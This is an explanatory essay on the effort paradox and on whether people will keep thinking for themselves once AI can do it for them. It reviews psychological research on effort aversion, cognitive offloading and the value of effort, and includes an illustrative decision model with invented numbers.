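# Effort, ease and the use of AI: whether people will go on thinking for themselves when they no longer have to

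## What is being asked about effort, ease and AI?

An office worker has an AI system write a report that a manager requires, reads it through and sends it. That evening the worker spends most of an hour on a crossword that an AI system could have solved in a moment, and would be annoyed if somebody read out the answers. Both tasks take thought and the worker could do either one without help, but chooses to do only the crossword that way.

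Psychologists have observed for more than a century that people avoid mental work when they can get the same result without it. Yet people also play chess, learn dead languages and set each other puzzles. Psychologists call this conflict the effort paradox. It has become a practical matter because AI systems that write, reason and plan can now take over much of the thinking that schools and employers require. If these systems come to do most paid work as well, fewer people may face anybody who demands results from them. Whether those people would still think hard about anything depends a good deal on why people hand thinking over today.

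### The terms

Mental effort means the deliberate, controlled use of attention and reasoning on a task, and the feeling that goes with it. It differs from difficulty. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) treats difficulty as a property of the task (seven items are harder to hold in mind than three) and effort as what a person puts in. Someone who knows algebra may still get a simple problem wrong because they didn't try. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) gives the example of a blurred picture, which can be hard to make out but take little effort. A dull task, such as filling in an expenses form, can be easy but take effort to concentrate on.

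Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental demands of a task. In *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) give everyday examples, such as following a satnav instead of remembering the route, or tilting one's head to look at a rotated image instead of rotating it mentally. People still do most of the thinking with this kind of offloading. Someone who uses a shopping list to remember items, for example, still has to think of them first.

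Delegation goes further, because it means handing a whole piece of thinking to an AI system and taking its result. *When Thinking Is Outsourced*, a study of Chinese university students, separates the two in much the same way: a person who keeps a calendar stores information externally, while a person who asks someone else to solve a problem has an outside agent do the cognitive work. Earlier tools mostly took over storage and calculation, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, and left people to compose their own thoughts, but generative AI can do the composing too.

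People can use AI a lot without delegating much of their thinking to it. One student might accept a chatbot's essay as it stands, while another asks the chatbot for objections and then argues with them. In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much 589 students and early-career workers used AI and how much they delegated to it, and found almost no correlation between the two (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). Figures on how many people use AI, or how often, are therefore a poor measure of how much thinking they have given up.

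Intrinsic motivation means doing something because the activity itself is rewarding, as the crossword is for the office worker. External pressure means demands for results that come from others, such as grades, wages, deadlines and competition. Both can apply to the same task, as when a student likes the subject of an essay and also needs the mark. Both can also motivate the use of AI. *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Shaping University Students’ Learning Behavior* describes students who use AI because they enjoy exploring with it, and others who use it to earn better grades or meet course requirements.

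People also differ in how much they seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with a questionnaire, in which people rate how far they agree with statements, including one about wanting a life full of puzzles. Low scorers are often called cognitive misers, meaning people who think sparingly and take mental shortcuts when those are good enough. The trait is fairly stable over the years, so a prediction about what "people" will do with AI is at best a prediction about an average.

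### Two predictions

One view is that people delegate because thinking is unpleasant. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, pooled 170 studies with 4,670 participants and found that groups who reported more mental effort on a task also reported more irritation, stress and discouragement. They concluded that mental effort is inherently aversive. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students and generative AI, applies a similar idea to AI, which it calls "the laziness of thought". It argues that ancestors who saved their mental resources for real threats survived, so offloading comes naturally to their descendants. If people dislike effort as such, they will go on delegating to the AI system after the manager is removed, because effort will feel the same and the system will still be there. This prediction doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation,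 which the study doesn't test.

The rival view is that people delegate because they are under pressure, and that they will go back to thinking for themselves when the pressure lifts. The office worker, for example, had a deadline. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* reports that students with a low opinion of AI kept using it anyway, and attributes this to the wish for efficiency, the example of other students and academic pressure. Someone who uses a tool they distrust because they are under pressure may well give it up later. The wish for efficiency fits either view, though, since it may come from a deadline or from a dislike of writing essays. Effort also seems to feel different depending on its source. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* links effort that a task requires with unpleasant feelings, and effort that people see as their own choice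 with pleasant ones.

Much of the disagreement is about whether results from assigned tasks apply to thinking that nobody asked for. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that it is unclear whether the 170 studies included any mental activity that participants had started of their own accord. David and colleagues had considered a version of this objection. They reasoned that if intrinsic motivation made effort less unpleasant, tasks that gave people more autonomy or feedback should have felt less unpleasant, and they found no sign of that. This reply is fair but partial, because even tasks that allow some freedom are assigned by a researcher or an employer.

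Employers can't be the whole explanation either. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites usage data in which more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations are not about work. People evidently use AI even when no manager is waiting for the result, although asking it for information is much less than handing over one's thinking.

### Do, delegate or drop

Both predictions leave out the possibility that a worker who no longer has to produce the report might neither write it nor have AI write it. A simple model includes this possibility, but its numbers are invented, so it is an illustration and not a finding about real people.

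Suppose that a person faced with a task can do it, delegate it or drop it, and picks whichever is worth most:

- Doing it is worth w·q(self) + m − c.
- Delegating it is worth w·q(AI) − k.
- Dropping it is worth 0.

Here w is how much the result matters to the person, and q is the quality of the result, from 0 to 1. The pleasure or meaning of doing the task is m, the effort of doing it is c, and the effort of asking the AI system and checking its output is k. In the experiment behind *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), much of the mental effort of working with AI came from writing the prompt.

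External pressure is part of w, because a manager or an examiner can make the result matter. The person's own need to know something can also make it matter, and that part of w remains when the manager is gone. In practice, it can be hard to tell w from m. A rough test is to ask what value would remain if AI did the job. A correct tax return is worth as much whoever filled it in, so its value belongs with w. The satisfaction of solving a crossword oneself belongs with m, because it disappears if AI solves it.

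The model draws on several earlier lines of work. Inzlicht and colleagues define the value of an effort as the worth of its likely outcomes, plus any reward from the effort itself, minus its cost. The do option above simplifies this formula. The comparison with an outside aid comes from research on reminders. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a person remembers 55% of items unaided and all of them with reminders. If an item remembered unaided earns 10 points and one remembered with a reminder earns 5, relying on memory is better because it earns an average of 5.5 points per item. If items remembered with a reminder earn 6 points, using reminders is better.

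Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a fuller model for the workplace, in which a worker also chooses how hard to check the AI system's output. In their model the worker delegates either completely or not at all, apart from exact ties, so a small difference in the ability to catch errors can change the choice. They consider only tasks that the worker would have found worth doing before AI. That is reasonable for a job, where people can't simply skip what they dislike, but it leaves out the option of dropping a task, which matters most when nobody insists that the task be done.

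A required essay might have w = 10, q(self) = 0.6, q(AI) = 0.9, m = 1, c = 4 and k = 1. The gap in quality is plausible, since AI systems have overtaken human experts on many well-defined tasks, as Margondai and colleagues document. Doing the essay is worth 6 + 1 − 4 = 3 and delegating it is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the person delegates. If the essay were no longer required, and w fell to 1 while everything else stayed the same, doing it would be worth −2.4 and delegating it −0.1. Even the small bother of asking and checking would be too much for an essay that hardly matters, so the person would drop it.

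The result is different for a private question that still matters, such as how to understand a diagnosis or a lease. With w = 6 and the other numbers as before, doing the thinking is worth 0.6 and delegating it is worth 4.4, so the person gives the question to AI even though no one is pressing them.

For the crossword, w = 0, m = 5, c = 3 and k = 1. The finished grid is worth nothing, so its quality doesn't affect either total. Doing the crossword is worth 2 and delegating it is worth −1, so the person does it by hand.

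| Task | w | Do | Delegate | Drop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required essay | 10 | 3 | 8 | 0 | Delegate |
| Same essay, no longer required | 1 | −2.4 | −0.1 | 0 | Drop |
| Private question that matters | 6 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0 | Delegate |
| Crossword | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Do |

The crossword still takes effort. In the model, people don't have to enjoy the strain, as long as they get something from the activity that outweighs it. David and colleagues similarly suggest that people may play chess despite the effort and not because of it. Erik Bijleveld, one of the three, likewise says in Radboud University's *Thinking hard ‘hurts’* that people do Sudoku puzzles for the reward. So even if thinking always feels unpleasant, people with free time and a capable AI system won't necessarily stop doing it.

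Easing the pressure, then, need not increase delegation, because people drop some thinking altogether. With the essay's numbers, delegating beats doing at every value of w, so as the stakes fall the person goes from delegating the essay to dropping it, and never goes back to writing it. Anyone who measured only delegation would see AI use fall and might conclude that people had gone back to thinking for themselves. Otto and colleagues describe a similar, well-supported theory of motivation, in which people put effort into a task only when success is important enough to justify it. *Will people be motivated to learn difficult disciplines and skills*, a forum essay, asks what people will do after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match human beings at most mental work). Its bleakest answer is a life of food, sex and simple visual stimuli such as TikTok, in which people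 would have dropped thinking more than delegated it.

Without AI, the person in the example would write the essay only if w were above 5. With AI, the essay gets written once w passes about 1.1. When w is between those values, using AI displaces no thinking, because the essay would not otherwise have been written. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes this distinction by counting the offloaded tasks that people would otherwise have left undone or passed to another person.

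In this model, once outside pressure lifts, people take back thinking they had delegated only if m is larger than c, as it is for the crossword but not for the essay. If the crossword carries a large prize, so that w = 12, and has the essay's values for quality, doing it is worth 9.2 and delegating it 9.8, so the person has AI fill in the grid. Without the prize, the person goes back to solving it themselves. The two predictions can then be restated as a disagreement about how common such tasks are. If thinking is nearly always more trouble than it is worth for its own sake, people freed from pressure will delegate what still matters to them and drop the rest. If a good deal of thinking is rewarding once nobody demands it, they will take much of it back.

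The model rests on two assumptions, and later evidence bears on both. One is that people have accurate beliefs about their own abilities, the AI system's abilities and the costs of using each. In the reminder experiments, people's choices depended partly on how good they believed their memory to be, and not only on how good it was. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* reports that people more averse to thinking believed AI saved more time. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. Such mistakes can change the outcome. For example, someone who puts the cost of asking and checking at 0.5 when it is 1 will delegate the unrequired essay when it would have been better to drop it.

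The model also assumes that a person's tastes, m and c, stay the same however often they delegate. Zhu and colleagues found that people who hand their core thinking to AI report lower intrinsic motivation, although their survey can't show which causes which. The mere presence of AI might also lower m. Inzlicht and colleagues observe that effort can feel meaningless when people can see an effortless way to the same end. They cite people who became less willing to join a gruelling charity event once they saw an easy way to raise money for the same cause. If the office worker's pleasure in the crossword fell from 5 to 2 for such a reason, doing it would be worth −1, no better than having AI do it, and the office worker would leave it blank.

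## Do people avoid thinking hard when they can?

The model above treats effort as a drawback. Psychologists made the same assumption for most of the twentieth century, although they had little direct evidence for it in the case of mental effort. In 1943 Clark Hull, an American psychologist who studied learning, proposed a "law of less work". It holds that if two actions have brought the same reward equally often, an animal or a person gradually comes to choose the one that takes less work. Hull had physical work in mind, and almost all the experiments that supported the law tested physical work too.

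Other psychologists soon applied the idea to thinking. Gordon Allport used it in 1954 to help explain prejudice. He wrote that people make crude generalisations because these save effort, "and effort, except in the area of our most intense interests, is disagreeable". In 1981 Shelley Taylor described human beings as "cognitive misers". That phrase leaves out Allport's exception, which would cover the chess players and crossword solvers.

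The usual evidence that people are cognitive misers was their reliance on mental shortcuts. But shortcuts also save time and can make an unmanageable problem manageable, so people might use them even if they don't mind effort. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, pointed out that many researchers had used effort avoidance to explain their results, but apparently nobody had tested it directly for mental work. They designed the demand selection task to test it.

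### Two decks of cards

In the first experiment, a participant sees two face-down cards on a screen, one orange and one green, each standing for a deck. The participant picks one, and it turns over to show a number. If the number is blue, the participant says aloud whether it is less than five. If it is purple, the participant says whether it is even. The card then turns face down and the participant chooses again, for a total of 500 choices.

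The decks differ only in how often the colour of the number changes. In the easier deck, the number has the same colour as the previous one 90% of the time, so the participant can usually keep applying the same rule. In the harder deck, the colour matches only 10% of the time, so the participant nearly always has to switch rules. Switching takes deliberate control and slows people down. The experimenters didn't tell participants how the decks differed, only that they could move between them as they liked and could favour one if it began to seem preferable.

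The 43 participants chose the easier deck 68% of the time on average, and 36 of them chose it more often than the harder one. People with no preference would have chosen it about half the time.

Participants might have had other reasons for this choice, and Kool and colleagues checked several:

- **Saving time.** People might have wanted to get the session over with. The experimenters therefore told them that it would last an hour however fast they worked.
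- **Avoiding errors.** People made slightly more mistakes on the harder deck (2.6% against 1.7%). But 14 participants happened to make more mistakes on the easier deck, and they still chose it 80% of the time.
- **Pleasing the experimenter.** People might have guessed what the experiment was about. Twelve participants said they had noticed no difference in how often the decks switched, even after hearing about it, and they chose the easier deck 71% of the time.

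The evidence on awareness is the thinnest, since it rests on twelve people, eight of whom mostly chose the easier deck. Someone who preferred one of the two rules could also have chosen the easier deck to keep using that rule. Kool and colleagues changed the decks to prevent this, and eight new participants still chose the easier deck 78% of the time.

The preference also appeared with other kinds of mental work. Given a choice between subtraction problems that required carrying a digit and problems that didn't, 16 participants chose the simpler ones 73% of the time. In a task with letters, 24 participants showed no preference during the first five minutes but a strong one by the third five-minute run, so they seem to have learned it from experience.

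People might still have avoided the harder option because each answer took longer and they wanted to finish each small task quickly. Kool and colleagues therefore had participants play a game in which they either filled or emptied a board of 88 squares, a few at a time. Partway through, the number of filled squares would suddenly change, so that someone who had been filling the board might now finish sooner by emptying it. Changing plan took mental work because the right key depended on the colour of the filled squares, which varied from move to move, and each colour called for the opposite key under the new plan. After such a change, participants took the slower route 43% of the time, compared with 34% when choosing a plan at the start of a game. They seem to have accepted a delay to avoid a mental switch, although Kool and colleagues acknowledge that habit could also have kept them on the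 old plan.

These experiments are good evidence of effort aversion, a tendency to choose the less effortful of two options when their results are equally good. The tendency is not very strong, though, and it varies a lot from person to person. Kool and colleagues tested each person's preference individually in the subtraction experiment and a later card experiment. Of the 35 people in the two experiments, 14 reliably preferred the easier option, 21 had no reliable preference, and nobody reliably preferred the harder one. In the card experiment, the people who were slowed most by rule changes also avoided them most, which suggests that the same task takes more effort for some people than for others.

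The decks also offered little besides effort. Neither was more interesting than the other or taught anything, and nobody could take pride in having picked the harder one. In the model's terms, w and m were the same for both decks and only c differed. The experiment is therefore a clean test of whether c exists, but it can't show how often c outweighs the pleasure of a real activity. Participants also couldn't choose to do nothing. People find doing nothing unpleasant too, according to *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing*.

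### What people will give up to avoid effort

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured how much people mind thinking hard, which a preference between two decks doesn't show. Their method, cognitive effort discounting, measures how much less a reward is worth to someone who has to think hard for it.

They used a memory task called the N-back. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the 1-back, the participant compares each letter with the one just before it. In the 4-back, the participant has to keep the last four letters in mind, in order, and update them every time a new one appears. All levels take the same amount of time.

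After practising every level, participants chose between repeating a harder level for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for less. The offer for the 1-back started at $1.00. It fell whenever the participant took it and rose whenever they turned it down, and each change was half the size of the last. After six choices the offer was close to the person's indifference point, the amount at which the two options are equally attractive. Someone who would do the 1-back for $1.00 but not for less would go through these steps:

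| Offer for the 1-back | Offer for the 4-back | Choice | New offer for the 1-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 1-back | $0.50 |
| $0.50 | $2.00 | 4-back | $0.75 |
| $0.75 | $2.00 | 4-back | $0.88 |
| $0.88 | $2.00 | 4-back | $0.94 |
| $0.94 | $2.00 | 4-back | $0.97 |
| $0.97 | $2.00 | 4-back | $0.98 |

This person values $2.00 earned on the 4-back the same as $0.98 earned on the 1-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the extra effort. The choices in the table are invented, but $0.98 was the actual average among the 25 younger adults in the study. Among the 25 older adults, whose average age was 75, it was $0.40, so on average they would give up $1.60 to avoid the 4-back.

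Participants then had to repeat one of the options they had picked, for the money offered, so their choices had real consequences. Their pay depended on keeping up their effort, not on their score. They did worse at harder levels and knew it, so they may have valued those levels less partly because they disliked doing badly. But harder levels lost value even after Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and speed.

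Participants again varied widely. Some took the easy option every time, while others always took the harder one for the extra money. People who discounted effort less also tended to score higher on need for cognition, although this link accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. The age difference also needs some caution, because *Aging and Economic Preferences*, a later meta-analysis, found no significant effect of age on willingness to make an effort overall. It found signs of an effect for mental effort in particular, but they came from few studies.

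People will also accept pain to avoid thinking. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020) had participants choose between 20 seconds of the N-back and 20 seconds of painful heat on the forearm. Each had five levels, from the 0-back to the 4-back and from mild to strong heat, and the experimenters adjusted both to the individual. Participants faced every pairing twice and had to go through with whatever they chose.

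They chose the heat about 28% of the time, and more often as the memory task got harder or the heat milder. The 28% depends on the temperatures used, so it doesn't show that thinking is less unpleasant than pain in general. The pattern of choices is more informative. It best fitted an aversion to the task that rises with the square of the N-back level, so going from the 3-back to the 4-back adds more than going from the 1-back to the 2-back.

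Effort and pain did differ in how they affected the speed of people's choices. People chose the memory task faster when the heat was more painful, but they didn't choose the heat faster when the memory task was harder. Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign that people avoid effort less automatically than they avoid pain. That seems right. Handing an essay to AI looks more like an ordinary decision, which different circumstances could change, than like snatching a hand from a stove.

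### Whether thinking feels bad

People might choose the easier option without finding the harder one unpleasant, just as they might take the shorter of two equally pretty walks. David and colleagues therefore looked at feelings instead of choices. Their meta-analysis of 170 studies, mentioned earlier, covered 358 tasks, from flight simulators to surgery. In every study, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire that engineers use to measure how demanding a task is.

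One question on the questionnaire measures effort: "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?" Another measures what it calls frustration, by asking how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed people felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, each extra point of effort went with 0.85 of a point more frustration on average.

Frustration rose steeply with effort, and about as steeply for people with and without a university education, and for tasks that suited their training and tasks that didn't. Of the 15 characteristics that David and colleagues examined, only the continent made a clear difference. Effort was associated with less frustration in studies from Asia than in those from Europe or North America. They suggest that long hours of schoolwork in some Asian countries may have made effort less unpleasant, but say that words such as "effort" and "annoyed"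 may also have different connotations in different languages.

The 0.85 describes how fast frustration rises with effort, not how frustrated people were. Their average frustration score was about 35 out of 100. The figure also compares the average scores of groups on different tasks, so it doesn't show that any one person feels worse when thinking harder. Nor does it show that effort causes frustration. David and colleagues mention that people might instead infer from their annoyance that a task took effort.

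Grund and colleagues published two objections in February 2026. One is that the effort question measures how difficult the task was, not how intensely people were thinking. The wording gives them some support, since it asks how hard people *had* to work. If they are right, the slope could arise because people fail more often at difficult tasks and find failure frustrating. David and colleagues found that ten features of the tasks and participants could not account for the link, but the rate of failure was not among the ten.

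The other objection is that the 170 studies may have included no thinking that people had started of their own accord. Grund and colleagues add that theories of intrinsic motivation predict the opposite result for such thinking, with more effort going along with fewer bad feelings. David and colleagues don't appear to have replied in print. Their original article concedes that most of the tasks could count as externally motivated, but counters that tasks with more freedom or feedback felt no better. Neither side has data on thinking that people choose to do, which is the case that matters most for people who no longer have to perform. Collecting it would mean asking people such as chess players and amateur historians how they feel while they are playing or doing research.

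An older experiment supports part of each position. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, had 401 students add up numbers in their heads for several minutes and rate their effort and discomfort every minute. Students who reported more effort on average also reported more discomfort, with a correlation of 0.61. The meta-analysis couldn't establish this link between individuals. But during the task, reported effort fell slightly while discomfort rose slightly, so the two can't be the same thing.

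Hsu and colleagues also asked the students how willing they would be to do another such task. Those who had ended the task in more discomfort were less willing, but the correlation was weak (−0.24), and discomfort accounted for little of the variation in willingness. Willingness had no significant connection with how much effort the students were making at the end. Still, the results suggest that people avoid thinking because of the discomfort that often comes with it, and a person who finds hard thinking comfortable may have little reason to hand it over.

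### Why thinking might be costly

Otto and colleagues compare several explanations for why people would want to avoid effort. These explanations have different implications for what would happen if people no longer had to work.

One account of mental effort relies on opportunity cost, the economic term for the value of the best other use of something. The opportunity cost of an evening spent on a tax return is the value of the next-best way to spend it. On this account, the mind has a limited capacity for deliberate thought, and whatever part of it goes to one task isn't available for another. The account treats the feeling of effort as a signal of what a person is missing. The feeling may be unpleasant for a good reason, since it pushes people to ask whether they could be doing something better.

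The theory has trouble explaining why the 3-back feels harder than the 2-back. If the best alternative to either is daydreaming, both tasks should feel equally hard, because a person gives up the same thing to do either one. Otto and colleagues suggest that people may still be able to daydream a little during the 2-back, but less during the 3-back.

A task's opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative, if it had a person's full attention, multiplied by the share of attention the task uses. To take invented numbers, if daydreaming is worth 10, and the 2-back uses 60% of a person's attention and the 3-back 80%, the opportunity costs are 6 and 8, so the 3-back should feel harder. If both tasks use all of a person's attention, both opportunity costs are 10, and the tasks should feel equally hard. The explanation therefore depends on how one defines the alternative and what it loses,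 and Otto and colleagues think the theory may leave too much room for choosing a definition that fits the results. The theory has some support, because opportunity costs partly explain why people's effort, tiredness and boredom go up and down during experiments.

If the theory is right, c depends on what else a person could be doing, so it isn't fixed for a given task. Losing a demanding job might then make hard thinking feel easier, because fewer urgent matters would compete with it. But the entertainment on a phone also competes with it, and would still be available. It isn't clear from the theory which of these would matter more, and this would probably vary from person to person.

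Opportunity cost also raises the question of why the mind's capacity is so limited. One answer is that the brain reuses internal representations for many tasks. This helps people learn, because what they pick up in one task carries over to others, but it also means that tasks can interfere with each other when done at once, so people have to concentrate on one and hold the others back. Kool's decks fit this account well, since both rules applied to the same numbers and used the same two answers. So does *Wagers for work*, an experiment that measured how much pay people wanted for slightly different versions of the N-back. According to Otto and colleagues, resisting distraction was among the parts of the task that added most to the pay people wanted.

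Another theory treats effort as the price of changing one's mind, in a literal sense. Before a card turns over, a person has some expectation about the right answer, and afterwards a different one. Information theory measures the distance between the two as

D = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)],

where q(x) is how likely each answer seemed beforehand, p(x) is how likely it seems afterwards, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If two answers were equally likely and one turns out to be certainly right, D is 1 bit. If there were eight equally likely answers, D is 3 bits. The theory predicts that thinking costs more the further it has to move a person from what he or she would have assumed anyway.

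A third theory is that deliberate thought feels hard because it relies on patterns of brain activity that take more energy to reach and hold. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Roughly four fifths of that goes on upkeep, and the rest varies with what the brain is doing. Because of how its regions connect, the brain can move between some patterns of activity more easily than between others.

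Researchers can't yet say which theory is right. Otto and colleagues trained small artificial neural networks to do the 1-back and the 2-back, and calculated how much effort each task required under the interference, information and energy theories. The 2-back required more effort under all three. Under the information and energy theories, at least, a task would take about as much effort whether or not a manager was waiting for the result, so free time alone wouldn't make people less inclined to delegate it.

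All these theories must also explain flow, the state in which someone is deeply absorbed in a demanding activity that feels almost effortless. A chess player in that state is surely exercising control. Otto and colleagues suggest that the feeling of effort may depend less on how much energy people use than on how little progress they notice in return. If so, hard thinking would feel worst when people seem to be making no progress.

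### Effort or waste?

Psychologist Nathalie André and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of that suggestion in *Do people really avoid effort?*, which reinterprets the principle of least effort as weighing effort against its benefits. André summarised the argument for The Conversation, writing that people avoid effort only when it leads nowhere or brings too little to justify it. Their case draws partly on research on child development. The International Congress of Infant Studies' *To try or not to try* similarly describes adults as working hard where it will do the most good and avoiding effort that isn't useful.

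The deck experiments can't show whether people dislike all effort or only wasted effort. The harder deck brought no more pay, so any extra effort on it was wasted, and people would avoid it in either case. Any experiment that follows Hull's law exactly has the same problem, because the law requires equal rewards.

The experiments with money are more useful. Effort on the 4-back wasn't wasted in any ordinary sense, since it earned at least a dollar more than the 1-back's opening offer. If people minded only effort that brings nothing, they should have taken the 4-back whenever it paid more, even by a few cents. On average they didn't come close to doing that. André and colleagues could reply that the extra money was too little to justify the effort. But effort needs justifying only if it is itself a drawback. Read that broadly, their claim is compatible with the view that effort is a drawback,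 and no choice people make could prove the claim wrong.

The claim is easier to test if it is treated as a claim about feelings. Two groups could do the same task and work equally hard. One group would earn money or make visible progress with every right answer, and the other would get neither. Experimenters would then make the task harder and ask people how they feel. If effort is unpleasant in itself, both groups should feel worse as the task gets harder. If people instead dislike wasting effort, only the second group should feel worse.

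The 170 studies can't replace such an experiment, because only 11 of the 358 tasks rewarded people according to how well they did. David and colleagues accept that they therefore can't rule out that the frustration came from a mismatch between effort and reward. They add that this is hard to test, because somebody who feels better when effort is rewarded may dislike the effort less, or may dislike it just as much but enjoy the reward. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports that most participants strongly preferred an easy task, while some chose a harder one at times, especially when they could expect a larger reward. Both explanations predict these choices, so choices alone do little to show which is right.

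Both explanations also predict that people will delegate much of their work to AI. If an AI system can produce an equally good report, writing it by hand is wasted effort for anyone who wants only the report. Their predictions differ when a person's own thinking provides something that AI can't. Someone who learns Italian for pleasure gets little from a translation app, which translates the menu without teaching the language. If people dislike only wasted effort, this learner can work hard at the grammar without minding. If people dislike effort itself, the learner minds the work but continues for the reward, and will give up sooner if progress slows or Italian starts to seem less worth knowing.

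## Why do people choose hard tasks they could skip?

It is hard to explain why people put more effort into something than the result requires. Hobbyists pay extra for kits they have to assemble, and mountaineers struggle for weeks to reach summits that are of no practical use to them. In 2018 Inzlicht and colleagues argued that the leading models of effort, including some of their own, were incomplete because they treated effort only as a drawback. The effort paradox is that people tend to avoid effort but sometimes value things more because they took effort.

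Effort can make people value its product more, or value the effort itself, and this can happen before, during or after the work. Inzlicht and colleagues found much more evidence about how people value the product than about how they value the effort. Most of the evidence concerns how people feel afterwards, so it is weaker on whether they will choose to think hard, since they make that choice before they start.

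### After, during and before

The best-known example of effort adding value afterwards is the IKEA effect, in which people value things they built themselves more than identical things somebody else built. In *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012), some participants assembled a plain storage box and others inspected one that was already assembled. The builders bid an average of $0.78 for their box, and the others bid $0.48. In another experiment, people bid $0.23 for origami they had folded themselves, while other people bid only $0.05 for the same pieces. Those other people bid $0.27 for origami by experts, so the amateurs valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued the experts' work.

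The effect depended on finishing. When the experimenters stopped some builders before the end, they bid $0.59 for the incomplete box, compared with $1.46 among people who had completed theirs. An unfinished box is a worse box, which must explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that effort adds value mainly by making success sweeter. Inzlicht and colleagues express this as a bonus proportional to the effort:

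value of the result after effort = V + b × e × V,

where V is what the result would be worth anyway, e is the effort and b is how strongly the person weighs it. If V is 10, e is 3 and b is 0.1, the result is worth 13. A failure worth −10 becomes −13, because losing hurts more after trying hard. If effort were rewarding in itself, the reward would arrive whether the person succeeded or failed.

Psychologists usually explain the IKEA effect as effort justification, in which people who have worked hard for something persuade themselves that it was worth it. For example, people who have worked to get into a group like the group more. The effect is weaker when they are paid enough, because they can then explain their effort by the money. But rats, pigeons, starlings and even locusts also place a higher value on food they have worked for, and locusts presumably don't justify their past decisions.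 Researchers who study animals therefore suggest a simpler explanation, that food seems better by contrast with the unpleasant state that came before it. On this explanation, effort adds value because it feels bad, so the finding is not evidence that anyone enjoys effort.

Flow is the main example of effort adding value during an activity. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi developed the idea in the 1970s, after asking people such as rock climbers and chess players why they pursued their activities. He found that they became absorbed when the challenge roughly matched their skill. A chess player gets bored against a beginner and anxious against a grandmaster, but may lose track of time against an equal. Clear goals help, and so does seeing at once whether a move has worked.

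Flow shows that people can enjoy very demanding activities. It is weaker evidence that they enjoy effort, because people in flow don't feel most of the strain that usually comes with concentrating.

Part of the appeal may be the sense of making progress. In *Making progress on the effort paradox*, Devine and Otto (2021) used a version of the demand selection task in which some participants could see how far through the session they were. This made people less inclined to avoid the harder option, and they even chose it over an easier one when only the harder one showed their progress. Crossword solvers can see similar progress with every answer they fill in. In this experiment, though, people put up with effort to get something else they wanted.

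Most of the evidence that people value effort before they make it comes from studies of charity. People give more money to a cause when the fundraising event is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. Players in a game also contribute more to a common fund if contributing means holding their hands in ice water. Inzlicht and colleagues call this work preliminary and note that adding miles to the run seems to make little difference. The amount of effort appears to matter less than having to make some effort at all.

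Many animals also work for food when the same food is available free, which is called contrafreeloading. They seem to like the effort, although they might also be checking that the source they have to work for still provides food. Office workers who do their own sums with a spreadsheet open could likewise enjoy the effort, or be checking that they can still do it.

### What mountaineers get out of it

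Mountaineering is a useful test because it lacks almost everything that normally makes an activity attractive. Greenbook, a market-research trade site, lists among its hardships extreme cold, frostbite, hunger, exhaustion, snow-blindness, altitude sickness and an "appallingly high death rate". Economists have traditionally explained choices by the satisfaction people get from what they consume, but this does little to explain why people climb. George Mallory's reason for wanting to climb Everest, "because it is there", doesn't explain much either.

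The economist Loewenstein (1999), in *Because It Is There*, examined climbers' written accounts of their expeditions and found motives such as mastery, meaning, and the wish to complete a goal. The last is the oddest, because a summit may matter little to people until they decide to climb it, after which they may press on when turning back would be wiser. Climbing can satisfy all these motives without being pleasant, but taking a helicopter to the top would satisfy none of them.

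Expedition books are limited as evidence because they were written by climbers who survived, were proud enough of the climb to write about it, and had time to improve the story. Mountaineering is also dangerous and physically demanding, so it may attract different people from those who like hard thinking. But the motives Loewenstein describes fit playing chess or learning a dead language at least as well as they fit climbing Everest.

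Michael Inzlicht describes a milder case in *Doing it the Hard Way*, an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain. As a young man he went hiking in Turkey with a guide who didn't know the route well. The hike should have taken two to four hours but took more than six, in burning heat, and he spent much of it wishing he were on the beach. By the next day he was pleased to have learned that he was tougher than he thought, and he says an easy walk would have taught him nothing.

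Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning*, tried to produce a small version of this by giving people tasks that were pointless by design. Inzlicht told Hidden Brain that one group saw a four-digit number and had to add three to each digit, while another had to add zero, which meant remembering the number and repeating it. Afterwards, the people who had added three rated their task as more important and more meaningful, and in at least some cases they felt more that they were learning or mastering something. In another of the paper's experiments, people did a piece of writing with or without ChatGPT's help, and those who wrote without it found the task more meaningful.

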